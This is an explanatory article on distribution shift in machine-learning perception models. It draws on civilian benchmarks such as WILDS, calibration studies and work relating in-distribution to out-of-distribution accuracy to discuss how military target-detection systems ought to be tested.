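# What civilian evidence on distribution shift shows about testing military perception systems

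## What distribution shift is and how military perception is tested

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine learning model and the data it later processes, in testing or in use. Models often lose accuracy when the data change, and an ordinary test score does not predict the loss. Civilian researchers have measured this effect for years in hospitals, on roads and in satellite images. Armed forces want to use the same kinds of model to find vehicles, ships and missiles in sensor data, but they publish much less about how such models perform.

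A military tester therefore has a large civilian literature to draw on and a small military one. Which civilian findings the tester can rely on, and under what conditions, depends largely on what changed between training and use. Researchers have fairly precise terms for these changes.

### What a test score measures

A perception model turns raw sensor data, such as the pixels of an image, into something a person or another program can act on, like the word "truck" or a box around the truck with a confidence score. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes perception as the second of four stages: sensors record the surroundings, perception components turn the recording into concepts, planning software picks an action, and controllers carry it out. A mistake in perception can therefore cause errors in both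 later stages.

A perception model learns to recognize a truck from labeled images rather than handwritten rules. People label many example images, and a training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, which can number in the hundreds of millions, until its outputs mostly match the labels. Developers hold back some of the examples as a test set, because a model can do well on its training images by fitting their quirks. The usual share is 10 to 30 percent, according to the US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). The simplest score on the test set is accuracy, the fraction of outputs that are correct. Testers also use precision, the fraction of flagged objects that are real, and recall, the fraction of real objects that the model flags.

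A test score, like an opinion poll, estimates a figure for a whole population from a sample. The test set is a sample from a distribution, *p(x, y)*, which describes how often each combination of input *x* and correct label *y* occurs. The model's true error rate is an average over that whole distribution. If a model gets 90 percent of 1,000 images drawn at random from that distribution right, its true accuracy is probably within about two percentage points of 90 percent.

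A perception system's test accuracy is its accuracy on the distribution that supplied the test images. If images in the field come from a different distribution, the error rate there is a separate quantity, and adding more test images from the original distribution only makes the estimate of the original error rate more precise. Hodge and colleagues use the term "closed-world assumption" for the belief that training, testing and use all draw on the same distribution.

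### Covariate, label and concept shift

Researchers sort shifts by which part of *p(x, y)* moves.

*Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) defines covariate shift as a change in the inputs, *p(x)*, while the correct label for any given input stays the same, so *p(y|x)* is stable. Hodge and colleagues give the civilian example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then used at night. In a military setting, a detector trained on vehicles in summer fields might have to find the same vehicles under snow, which changes the images but not the correct labels. The viewing angle can also change, as it did for an experimental Air Force missile detector. Other causes include a camera that has started to blur, or a car built for American roads and imported to Britain.

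Covariate shift is the kind of distribution shift that statisticians know best how to correct. They use importance weighting, which weights each old test example by the ratio of new *p(x)* to old *p(x)*, so examples that are more common in the new conditions than in the old count more. The correction needs some overlap between the old and new data, so it cannot account for snow if the old data contain none.

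Label shift is a change in how common each class is, *p(y)*, while the appearance of each class, *p(x|y)*, stays the same. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) includes chest X-ray models used where the share of patients who are ill has changed. The military version can be severe, because targets are rare in the field and common in test sets. Suppose a detector finds 90 percent of missile launchers and raises a false alarm on 5 percent of the images without one. On a test set where half the images contain a launcher, about 95 percent of its alarms are correct. In a search area where one image in a hundred contains a launcher, only about 15 percent of its alarms are correct, although neither the detector nor the appearance of launchers has changed. Accuracy rises slightly, from 92.5 to about 95 percent, because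 most of the images now contain no launcher and the detector classifies 95 percent of those correctly.

Concept shift is a change in *p(y|x)*, which means that the correct label for the same input changes. When doctors revise the threshold for a disease, a scan that used to count as healthy may no longer do so. If an army captures enemy tanks and uses them, a model that labels that type of tank "hostile" will be wrong about the captured ones, even when the images are identical to those it was trained on. Monitoring the inputs will not reveal a pure concept shift, because *p(x)* may not have changed, so someone has to check the labels.

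*Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) uses "label shift" in the narrow sense above, whereas Hodge and colleagues also include cases where a new class appears. Those cases matter a good deal to military testers, because a model with a fixed list of vehicle types will label a new type as one of the types on its list.

Real changes rarely involve only one kind of shift. A winter campaign brings snow, a different mix of vehicles and fresh white paint at the same time. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) notes that covariate and label shift are the most popular assumptions partly because they are easy to compute with. Critics object that neither alone is enough for common problems.

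Theorists have tried to turn these distinctions into a guarantee. The general form is a sum:

error in use ≤ error in training conditions + size of covariate shift + size of concept shift

Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, found a flaw in the earlier versions. The last term compares the old and new labelling rules at the same inputs, but the old rule is undefined for new inputs outside the range of the old ones, so the term can take any value. Chen and Xia instead pair old inputs with nearby new ones and compare labels across the pairs, which makes it possible to estimate both shift terms from samples.

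The repair is of limited use to a military tester because it needs labelled data from the new conditions, which is usually missing. The bound also grows with how sharply the model's output can change as the input changes, so it may be too loose to be useful for a brittle model.

### New domains and changed proportions

Shifts can also be described by where the new data come from. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark of real-world shifts, treats all the data as a mixture of domains. A domain is a source of similar data, such as one hospital or one camera. The mixture is *P* = Σ *q_d P_d*, where *P_d* is the distribution within domain *d* and *q_d* is that domain's share of the total.

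In domain generalization, none of the test domains appear in training. For example, developers train a tumour detector on slides from a few hospitals and test it on slides from another, or train an animal classifier on images from some wildlife cameras and test it on images from others. The usual aim is a low average error on the new domains. In subpopulation shift, every test domain appears in training and only the domains' shares *q_d* change. The usual aim in this case is to do well on the worst domain.

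The two cases call for different work from a tester. Suppose a model is right on 95 percent of temperate images and 60 percent of desert images, and one-twentieth of the test set is desert. The overall score is about 93 percent. In a desert, the model's accuracy drops to 60 percent, which the tester could have found by scoring the desert images in the test set separately. If the test set contains no desert images, the tester can't get that figure from the existing results, and someone has to collect new images.

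Some cases are mixed. One satellite-image task in WILDS has training images from before a certain year and test images from after it, but both sets cover the same world regions. Koh and colleagues also mention domains that are present in training but very rare. Much military data is probably like this, with only a handful of images of the system that matters most.

Both descriptions are needed. A new hospital is a new domain, and it can bring a different scanner (covariate shift), sicker patients (label shift) and doctors who label scans differently (concept shift).

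### Whether the confidence figure means anything

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each output. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that nine in ten of the outputs it marks 90 percent are correct. The common measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. Testers sort the outputs into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of outputs in it. If a bin holds 100 detections marked 90 percent and 60 are correct, its gap is 30 percentage points.

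Calibration matters most when nobody can check a detection in time. An operator might act on detections above a confidence threshold and send the rest to an analyst, but this only works if the model's confidence falls when its accuracy does.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested how image models perform on degraded satellite and aerial images. They trained a simple classifier on top of each of 16 models, then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the images at five levels of severity. On clean images, average accuracy was 0.84 and calibration error was around 0.04. Under the heaviest cloud, accuracy fell to 0.15 and calibration error ranged from 0.32 to 0.82 depending on the model, nearly always because the model was overconfident. Motion blur did much less harm.

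The heaviest cloud covers the whole image, and a human analyst couldn't read land use through it either. But an analyst would know that, while these models' confidence stayed high. Standard repairs did not help much. Temperature scaling, which rescales a model's raw scores by one constant fitted on clean data, could not correct the overconfidence. A more complex probabilistic classifier roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

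Other work is more encouraging. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, such as a change of mammography scanner. Models adapted from foundation models (large models pretrained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than models trained from scratch, both before and after the shift. Improving calibration under shift often made it somewhat worse on the original data. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) reports a stronger result. Recent models had lower calibration error on a re-collected version of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, than on the original, while older models had higher error. That result calls for a little caution, because a model that is underconfident on the original data will look better calibrated as its accuracy falls towards its confidence, even if it is no better at detecting when it is likely to be wrong.

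The cloud experiment seems closer to military use, at least for overhead imagery. In that experiment, overconfidence increased more in models pretrained on satellite and aerial images than in those pretrained on ordinary photographs.

### Developmental and operational testing

A US weapons programme goes through two main stages of testing, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. In developmental testing, contractors and government engineers examine the design before initial production. In operational testing, government testers judge whether the system is effective and suitable in realistic conditions, before full-rate production.

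The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), an expert study for the Department of the Air Force (DAF), describes two stages of testing. Developmental testers check the system against its technical specifications and the contract. Operational testers then have representative personnel use it in conditions as close as possible to those they expect in combat. A system that fails operational testing goes back to developmental testing.

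The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) adds rules about data for systems that contain machine learning. Developers have a training set, a validation set for tuning and a test set that they share with the testers. The validation set comes from the same population as the training data, and the test set may as well, so a good score on either may reflect only in-distribution performance. To guard against this, the testers withhold a fourth, independent test set from the developers. It must be "operationally representative" and include both familiar and out-of-distribution examples. The manual also suggests measuring how far the test data differ from the training data and how closely they match the operational environment.

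Both stages rest on the assumption that test conditions represent use. Developmental testing relies on the specification to represent wartime conditions, and operational testing relies on the range and its crews. Testers have always had to assume this, and for aircraft the assumption is fairly safe. An aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly with speed and altitude, so testers can test at chosen points and interpolate between them. Physics also tells them where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. The Department of Defense's guidebook warns that many machine learning models lack both advantages. A small change in input can produce a large change in output, failures can be scattered between the test points, and usually no theory predicts where. For such models, standard test designs make the system look more predictable than it is.

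The National Academies committee said fielded models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data. It concluded that the old sequence of separate stages fails for AI, and that testing must continue after fielding, with retraining as conditions change. GAO reports that the Secretary of Defense ordered staff cuts at the Pentagon's operational test office in May 2025 and a reduction in test oversight that November. As of March 2026, according to GAO, the department planned to revise its weapon-testing policies by the end of the year.

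No test range can stage every condition, so testers will have to reason about some of them from evidence gathered elsewhere. A civilian result is a plausible substitute when the same part of the distribution changed by a similar amount, and when the change had nothing to do with the model. That last condition holds when a hospital buys new scanners, but it can fail in war because an enemy may repaint its vehicles in response to the sensor overhead. The guidebook lists adversary responses among the ordinary causes of declining performance.

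## How WILDS measures the loss from real-world shift

Before using a civilian result in place of a military test, a tester needs to know how much the shift itself reduced accuracy. Scores can also drop because the new data is harder, so the drop alone doesn't measure the effect of the shift. WILDS is useful partly because it provides a way to separate the two causes.

Earlier benchmarks mostly used artificial shifts. Researchers recoloured handwritten digits, added noise to photographs, or trained a model on cartoons and tested it on photos. Such tests isolate one change, but their results do not always carry over to real conditions. Koh and colleagues cite a method that made models more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on real satellite images. They built WILDS by adapting ten existing datasets, working with specialists who already had to deal with shift in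 their own fields.

| Dataset | What the model does | Domains | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | Names the animal in a wildlife-camera photo | 323 cameras | New cameras |
| Camelyon17 | Detects tumour in a small patch of lymph-node tissue | 5 hospitals | New hospital |
| RxRx1 | Identifies the genetic treatment that cells received | 51 laboratory batches | New batches |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Predicts how a molecule will do in laboratory tests | 120,084 molecular scaffolds | New scaffolds |
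| GlobalWheat | Draws boxes around heads of wheat in field photos | 47 imaging sessions | New countries |
| CivilComments | Flags toxic online comments | 8 identities mentioned, toxic or not | Proportions of groups |
| FMoW | Classifies buildings and land use in satellite images | 16 years, 5 world regions | Later years, and proportions of regions |
| PovertyMap | Estimates wealth from satellite images | 23 countries, urban and rural | New countries, and urban or rural |
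| Amazon | Predicts a star rating from the text of a review | Thousands of reviewers | New reviewers |
| Py150 | Completes Python code | 8,421 code repositories | New repositories |

To be included in WILDS, a dataset had to meet three criteria. The shift had to cause a large drop in the performance of standard models. The measure of success had to be one that people in the field cared about. The split between training and test data had to match a real use. Ecologists keep installing new cameras, for example, so iWildCam tests models on cameras that are not in the training data.

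The third criterion was "potential leverage", meaning that the training data had to give a model some chance of coping with the shift. Each dataset therefore has training examples from several domains, labelled by domain. Camelyon17's training slides come from three hospitals that stain them differently, so a model could in principle learn to ignore the colour of the stain. If a military developer's images all come from one sensor, a model trained on them has no differences between sensors to learn from.

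Koh and colleagues also restricted WILDS to shifts that do not depend on the model. This excludes fraud and malware detection, where people change their behaviour to evade the detector.

### Separating the shift from harder data

The wheat images illustrate the measurement problem. A model trained on images from five European countries scored 77.1 percent on other European images and 51.2 percent on test images from North America and Australia, a drop of about 26 points. But wheat grows more densely in some regions than in others, and tightly packed heads are hard to tell apart. If the test fields were harder, a model trained on images of those fields would also have scored below 77 percent.

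Let *A*(old, new) be the accuracy of a model trained on old data and tested on new data. The drop that a tester sees then has two parts:

*A*(old, old) − *A*(old, new) = [*A*(old, old) − *A*(new, new)] + [*A*(new, new) − *A*(old, new)]

The first bracket is the difference in difficulty. The second is the drop in performance caused by the shift, measured on the same test data with different training data.

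All these numbers are available for a genomics dataset that Koh and colleagues considered for WILDS but left out. The task is to predict where a protein called MAX binds to DNA. A model trained on several types of cell scored 68.3 on those types and 45.0 on liver cells. A model trained on liver cells scored only 57.6 on liver cells. Of the 23.3-point drop, 10.7 points reflect harder data and 12.6 reflect the shift. The liver measurements were of lower quality, which probably explains some of the difficulty. The division is approximate because the liver model was trained on one cell type and the other model on several.

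The test-to-test comparison trains and tests a model on the new data. It measures the second bracket directly, but a fair version needs as many labelled training examples from the new conditions as from the old ones, and none of the ten WILDS datasets had enough. A developer with that many labels could train on them and would have little need to worry about the shift.

The mixed-to-test comparison needs fewer labelled examples from the new conditions than training on those conditions alone. Researchers replace some of the old training examples with labelled examples from the new conditions, keeping the total the same, then test this mixed model and the original model on the same new data. For wheat, WILDS moved half the test images into training. The mixed model scored 63.3 percent on the remaining half and the original model scored 49.6 percent, a gap of 13.7 points, or about half the raw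 drop.

The mixed model has to handle both kinds of data and may be trained on only a little of the new kind, so its score probably understates what a model trained fully on the new conditions could do. The true loss from the shift may be more than 13.7 points. The comparison also shows whether one model can handle both conditions. If the mixed model fails on the new data too, a better training method is unlikely to help.

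The train-to-train comparison tests one model twice, on held-out data from the old conditions and on data from the new ones. Like every comparison, it needs enough labels from the new conditions to score the test, but it needs none for training. Its result also includes any difference in difficulty between the two sets of data. Koh and colleagues accepted this limitation for iWildCam because they had assigned hundreds of cameras to training or testing at random, so the test cameras should be about as hard as the others. A military tester comparing a home range with a foreign theatre can't assume that the two are equally hard. Unfortunately, train-to-train is also the comparison that such a tester is most likely to be able to run.

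### What the 2021 tests found

The tests used standard models of the time, such as the ResNet and DenseNet image networks. The figures are now out of date, and newer models do better, particularly on iWildCam and FMoW. Scores are percentages, except on PovertyMap, which is scored by the correlation between predicted and actual wealth.

| Dataset | Measure | Comparison | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
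|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | Accuracy | Train-to-train | 93.2 | 70.3 |
| iWildCam | Macro F1 | Train-to-train | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Py150 | Accuracy on method and class names | Train-to-train | 75.4 | 67.9 |
| GlobalWheat | Detection accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 63.3 | 49.6 |
| RxRx1 | Accuracy | Mixed-to-test | 39.8 | 29.9 |
| FMoW | Accuracy in the worst region | Mixed-to-test | 48.6 | 32.3 |
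| PovertyMap | Correlation, worse of urban and rural | Mixed-to-test | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| OGB-MolPCBA | Average precision | Random split | 34.4 | 27.2 |
| Amazon | Accuracy for the 10th-percentile reviewer | Average against worst | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| CivilComments | Accuracy in the worst group | Average against worst | 92.2 | 56.0 |

The last three rows use still weaker comparisons. One uses a random split, which shuffles old and new data together before dividing them. The other two compare a model's average score with its score on the people or groups it handles worst. Neither approach holds difficulty constant, so the largest gap in the table, for CivilComments, is also one of the least certain. For example, annotators may disagree more about comments that mention some groups.

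The tumour result comes from a test hospital that Koh and colleagues chose because its slides looked the most different from the rest. The same models scored 84.9 percent at another hospital that had supplied no training slides, although that figure is slightly high because the researchers used that hospital to decide when to stop training. When they moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into training, accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0 to 82.9 percent. So the shift accounts for at least about half of the 23-point drop. The rest could be because the test hospital's slides were harder, or because one slide was too few to learn from.

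Accuracy at the test hospital also varied a lot between training runs. The researchers trained the model ten times with the same settings, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The standard deviation across runs was 6.4 points, so two of these models could easily differ by ten points. Their scores at the other new hospital were much closer together and did not reliably identify the better model. A military tester should probably treat a test result as applying only to the particular trained model tested, because the result may no longer hold if the developer retrains the model, even with the same settings.

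How the developer selects a model also affects its accuracy. When the researchers chose settings by accuracy at the training hospitals rather than at a new one, accuracy rose from 93.2 to 98.7 percent at the training hospitals but fell from 70.3 to 65.8 percent at the test hospital.

For iWildCam, the size of the loss depends heavily on the measure. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro F1 averages it over species, so a rare cat counts as much as a common turkey. On new cameras, macro F1 fell by 16 points, while accuracy fell by only about four, from 75.7 to 71.6 percent. About a third of the photos contain no animal, and a model can keep a respectable accuracy by getting those and the common species right. Overall accuracy would therefore have hidden most of this loss from ecologists, who care most about the rare species. A military analyst, who may care most about a launcher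 that appears in very few images, would have the same problem.

An average over sites can hide just as much. The wheat gap averages 13.7 points, but it ranges from about 1 point at a site in Saskatchewan to 31 points at one in Arizona, where accuracy fell from 48.9 to 17.9 percent. The Arizona photos were hard even for the mixed model because they have strong contrast and leaves hide some of the wheat. Koh and colleagues could not say exactly what caused the losses. The crop's growth stage did not seem to be the main cause, but the sensor and the wheat variety both tended to change with the site.

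### Satellite images and combined shifts

Functional Map of the World (FMoW) is the WILDS dataset closest to military imagery. IARPA (2017), the research agency of the US intelligence community, launched it as a public contest to classify points of interest in satellite images. Contestants worked with a million annotated images in 63 classes, including airports, oil wells, ports and shipyards, according to C4ISRNET's *Differentiating a port from a shipyard is a new kind of problem* (2018). Topcoder, which hosted the contest, said that intelligence analysts and others use such data for decisions about defence and humanitarian work.

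The match is still only partial. The classes are fixed facilities and types of land use, so the task is closer to surveying a country's infrastructure than to finding vehicles, which is what a targeting system usually has to do. The WILDS version uses ordinary colour images, with no radar or infrared. It also shrinks every image to 224 by 224 pixels, though some originals are thousands of pixels wide, which must remove a lot of fine detail.

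Koh and colleagues trained the model on images from before 2013 and tested it on images from 2016 onwards. Average accuracy fell from 59.7 to 53.0 percent, and to 48.1 percent on images from 2017, the latest year. These are moderate losses for a task with 62 classes. The loss was much larger in Africa, where accuracy fell from 69.1 to 32.3 percent, while the other four regions lost about 3 to 11 points.

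On the older images, the model did better in Africa than in Europe, Asia or the Americas. A tester who measured the shifts in region and time separately would have found that Africa was about 9 points above the average on old images and that the average loss over time was 6.7 points. Adding the two effects gives a forecast of about 62 percent for recent African images, which is 30 points too high.

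The mixed-to-test comparison suggests that much of this loss is a real effect of the shift. When half of the training images were recent and the total number was unchanged, accuracy in the worst region was 48.6 percent instead of 32.3. It is less clear why the loss was so large in Africa. Few training images came from Africa, but the same was true of Oceania, which had no comparable loss. Africa also has fewer recreational facilities and more single-family homes in its mix of classes than other regions, and construction there may have changed more over the period. A new satellite sensor came into use in 2014, but accuracy declined gradually over the years instead of dropping sharply at that point.

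PovertyMap shows a milder version of the same pattern. In new countries, the model's overall correlation with actual wealth fell by 0.04, but the lower of its urban and rural correlations fell by 0.12, even though the training data included both kinds of area. In the Amazon reviews, however, moving to new reviewers did not widen the differences between reviewers. Shifts do not always compound, and a tester could not have told from the separate FMoW tests that they would compound in that dataset.

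Many test plans vary one factor at a time to save money, but for a perception model this can miss the worst case. If a system will operate in a new region and a new season at the same time, at least some of the test images need to combine the two.

### Training methods that did not close the gap

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, a measure of error, over all training examples. Koh and colleagues tried three existing methods that also use the domain each example came from.

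CORAL adds a penalty when the model's internal features have different averages and correlations in different domains. If one hospital's slides produce systematically different features from another's, the penalty pushes the two together. IRM, short for invariant risk minimization, penalizes features for which the best final classifier differs between domains. The idea is that a reliable cue should predict the label in the same way everywhere. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimization) replaces the average loss with the loss in the worst domain:

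minimize over models: the maximum over domains *d* of the average loss in *d*

| Dataset | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| FMoW, worst region | 32.3 | 31.7 | 30.0 | 30.8 |
| CivilComments, worst group | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

Outside CivilComments, the three methods generally failed to beat ordinary training, and some made the results much worse. When the researchers tuned the strength of the CORAL and IRM penalties, the best setting on most datasets was the weakest one they tried, which is the closest to ordinary training.

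Even on CivilComments, the exception, the special methods account for little of the improvement. Toxic comments are a minority in the dataset, and ordinary training does badly on them. Showing the model toxic and non-toxic comments equally often raised the worst-group accuracy to 69.2 percent, almost as high as Group DRO's. The CORAL and IRM versions also gave extra weight to small groups, which seems to explain their gains.

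The difference between CivilComments and the other datasets makes sense because every group in CivilComments appears in the training data, so giving more weight to a neglected group can help. Reweighting cannot supply data from a domain that is missing from training, such as a fourth hospital, and these results give little reason to expect a general-purpose method to make up for the missing data.

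Methods aimed at a known cause have done better. Slides like these vary between hospitals mainly because of differences in staining. Earlier researchers closed the gap on a similar dataset, drawn from the same slides, by randomly altering the stain colours during training. A military developer who knows that a new sensor has a different noise pattern could similarly try varying the noise during training.

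The 2021 comparison did not settle how well general methods work, either. CORAL and Group DRO were designed for somewhat different problems, and a flaw in how the researchers estimated the IRM penalty may explain IRM's very poor score on iWildCam. Within months, the Stanford AI Lab reported that a newer method, Fish, led on several WILDS datasets. Stanford has since added unlabelled data to eight of the ten datasets, so researchers can test methods that learn from new conditions without labels. Armed forces also often have plenty of unlabelled images.

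### Shifts that did little harm

Koh and colleagues also published results for datasets that they had considered and rejected. Several had real shifts that cost little or no accuracy.

BDD100K is a collection of driving images from tens of thousands of drivers. The task was to identify which of nine kinds of object, such as buses, pedestrians and traffic lights, appear in an image. A model trained on a roughly even mix of daytime and non-daytime images had an accuracy of 87.1 percent on that mix and 89.7 percent on non-daytime images alone. Another model, trained on images from New York, scored 87.9 percent there and 86.9 percent in California.

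These were train-to-train comparisons, so an easier test set could hide a small loss. The night result is also weak evidence about completely new conditions, because the training set already included night images. Still, the model lost one point when it moved from one side of the United States to the other, so a new location does not always cause a serious loss.

The task probably explains much of this. Two tail lights are enough to show that an image contains a car, but drawing an accurate box around that car in the dark is harder. Other researchers had found that models that locate objects or outline them pixel by pixel did worse at night on the same driving images. Likewise, a military system that only flags images containing some kind of vehicle may hold up under a shift that makes another system fail at locating the vehicle and naming its type. Results on one task therefore don't establish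 how well a system would do on the other, even with the same sensor and scenes.

Time made little difference to models that predict star ratings from reviews. Koh and colleagues trained one model on Amazon reviews written up to 2013 and another on later reviews, then tested both on the same set of later reviews. The first model was at most 1.1 points worse in any year. On reviews from Yelp, a site for rating local businesses, the largest loss was about 3 points. These are test-to-test comparisons, so they are stronger evidence than the driving results.

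Results were more mixed when the shift was between types of product. A model trained on reviews of books, films, household goods and electronics scored 75.4 percent on those categories and 83.1 percent on beauty products, which were not in its training data. Beauty reviews are apparently easier. On clothing it scored 75.2 percent, while a model trained on clothing reviews scored 83.0 percent, so the shift lowered the score by about 8 points. A simple before-and-after comparison would not have shown this loss, because the first model scored almost the same on clothing as on its own categories. For most other categories the loss was small or absent.

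The New York stop-and-frisk data show the opposite error, a large gap that shift did not cause. Between 2009 and 2012, police recorded hundreds of thousands of stops of pedestrians they suspected of carrying a weapon, and the model had to predict from the officer's form whether the person had one. Koh and colleagues, who say they oppose the policy, used the records as an example of biased real-world data. They set the model's threshold so that it found 60 percent of all weapons. At that setting, 36 percent of the white pedestrians it flagged had a weapon, compared with about 13 percent of the Black pedestrians it flagged. This share, the model's precision, was also much lower in the Bronx than in Manhattan.

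A shortage of training examples does not seem to explain why the model did badly on some groups. Black and Hispanic pedestrians made up more than 90 percent of the stops. The researchers also trained a model only on stops of Black pedestrians, using the same number of examples, and precision for that group did not improve. Training only on stops in the Bronx did not help in the Bronx either. The researchers suggest that the records are noisier for some groups, possibly because of biased policing. Police were also much more likely to stop Black people who had no weapon, and precision tends to fall when a smaller share of a group has one.

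The same check would help a military tester. Suppose a detector does badly in forests. If training on more forest images fixes the problem, the training data were at fault. If it doesn't, the sensor may not be recording enough through the trees, and paying for more labels would waste money.

Chance also explains some of the gaps between groups. In the Yelp data, average accuracy was 71.5 percent, but accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile was 56.0 percent. Each reviewer had only 25 reviews in the test, so the model would do badly on some reviewers by chance. If it had been equally good for everyone, accuracy at the 10th percentile would still have been about 60 percent. A tester who has 25 images of each of many target types should expect the worst type to look bad even if the model handles them all equally well.

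Because Koh and colleagues admitted only datasets with large drops, the average drop in WILDS does not estimate the drop to expect elsewhere. Including the rejected datasets wouldn't fix this, because those reported are only examples of what the researchers examined and rejected. WILDS therefore can't be used to work out how often a natural shift does serious harm. A tester who has no data yet from a new theatre should treat a loss of 20 points and a loss of nearly zero as both possible, and collect enough labelled images there to measure the loss.

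## Whether ordinary test scores and newer models predict performance after a shift

Until someone has labelled images from a new theatre, a tester may have only ordinary test scores. The tester can't predict from these how much accuracy a model will lose, but they may still help in choosing between models, because the models that are most accurate in-distribution are often the most accurate out-of-distribution too.

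### Accuracy on the line

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour classifiers to some of the strongest neural networks of the time. They scored each model on held-out data from the training distribution and on shifted data, then plotted one score against the other. For many shifts, the points lay close to a straight line. On FMoW, the satellite dataset in WILDS, the line accounted for 98 percent of the variation among 162 models.

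The points line up best on a rescaled axis. Miller and colleagues used the probit scale, which converts an accuracy into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 97.7 percent becomes 2. If Φ⁻¹ stands for this conversion, the relation is

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ *a* × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy) + *b*

If *a* is 0.7 and *b* is 0, a model with 84 percent accuracy on the old data gets about 76 percent on the new data. A model with 97.7 percent on the old data drops to about 92 percent, so it still scores higher than the first model.

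Changing a model's training time, settings or amount of training data usually moved it along the line. Models trained on as little as 1 percent of a standard photo collection did worse on both tests but stayed on the line.

Miller and colleagues suggest why models' scores before and after a shift might fall on a line. In their simplified example, two classes of data form round clouds of points in a space with thousands of dimensions. A shift changes the distance between the clouds and their width, and moves them in a random direction. With so many dimensions, that direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to the one a model uses to tell the classes apart, so the movement hardly affects any model. The slope of the line then depends only on how the distance between the clouds changes relative to their width. The argument fails if the direction isn't random. An adversary who knows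 the models can choose a direction that harms one of them far more than another with the same test score.

Fitting the line requires scoring several models on labelled data from the new conditions. A tester could then estimate a later model's accuracy in those conditions from its ordinary test score alone. Another method needs no labels from the new conditions. *A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) describes work showing that when accuracy follows a line, the rate at which pairs of models agree with each other often follows nearly the same line. A tester can measure agreement on unlabelled images and use the resulting line to predict accuracy. The survey notes that neither relation holds for every shift, and without labels it is hard to know whether a particular shift is an exception.

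The line fits well across thousands of models, but the models in these experiments ranged from very weak to very strong. A buyer is more likely to be comparing three good models whose scores differ by a point or two, and small departures from the line could easily reverse their order after a shift.

### Effective robustness

A model may do well after a shift just because it is a better model in general. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, defined effective robustness to separate this from any special ability to cope with the shift. It is the model's distance above the line:

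ρ(*f*) = acc_new(*f*) − β(acc_old(*f*))

Here acc_old and acc_new are model *f*'s accuracy before and after the shift, and β gives the accuracy after the shift that the line predicts for an ordinary model with the same accuracy before it.

For example, suppose model A scores 80 percent on the old test and 75 percent on the new one, while model B scores 90 and 76. Ordinary models that score 80 on the old test usually score 70 on the new one, and those that score 90 usually score 80. Model A's effective robustness is then 75 − 70 = 5 points, and model B's is 76 − 80 = −4 points. Model B is still one point more accurate in the new conditions, so a buyer who cares only about those conditions should choose it. Effective robustness is more useful to a developer checking whether a training method improves accuracy in the new conditions by more than the model's old test score would predict.

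Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, the change in accuracy on the new test when a developer applies a method to a given model. Relative robustness can be negative even when effective robustness is positive. On one set of video frames, models trained to resist tiny adversarial changes to an image had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. For one common network, their average relative robustness on those frames was −8.5 points, because the training had lowered accuracy on both tests.

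Across 204 models trained on ImageNet, most methods meant to improve robustness did not raise accuracy under natural shifts beyond what ordinary test accuracy would predict. Robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise or simulated fog, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. A contractor who shows that a detector copes with simulated fog has therefore given only limited evidence of how it will perform in a new theatre.

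Training on larger and more varied data was the main exception, but its gains were small. On a re-collected version of ImageNet, the best such models were about 1 to 2 points above the line. More data did not always help. One model trained on a collection of 300 million images was 1.1 points above the line, while another trained on the same collection was slightly below it.

### When the line fails

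Among the natural shifts that Miller and colleagues tested, the tumour slides in WILDS are the clearest case in which ordinary test accuracy poorly predicted accuracy after the shift. Models that scored about 95 percent at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent at the new hospital. Averaging each type of model over ten training runs did not remove this spread. Pretraining on ImageNet did not make ordinary accuracy a better predictor, but strongly altering the training images reduced the variation.

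One possible cause is that patches from the same slide look alike, so thousands of them contain much less information than the same number of unrelated images would. In a separate experiment, Miller and colleagues built a test set from many altered copies of a few photos, and scores after the shift became much more scattered. Military test sets probably have the same weakness when most of their images come from a few flights over the same parked vehicles.

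How closely models follow the line also depends on the type of image degradation. For small photographs with simulated fog, the line accounted for 99 percent of the variation between models. With random noise added independently to every pixel, it accounted for only 44 percent, but this rose to 93 percent when the noise had the same statistical pattern as the photos. A tester can't assume that the line holds for a new sensor just because it held for bad weather.

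In some cases the relation reverses. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, showed this on a version of FMoW in which the type of building or land use was correlated with the region of the world. They corrupted each training label with 50 percent probability, trained more than 400 models, and tested them on the original WILDS test images. Among models that had memorized every training label, including the wrong ones, higher in-distribution accuracy went with lower out-of-distribution accuracy.

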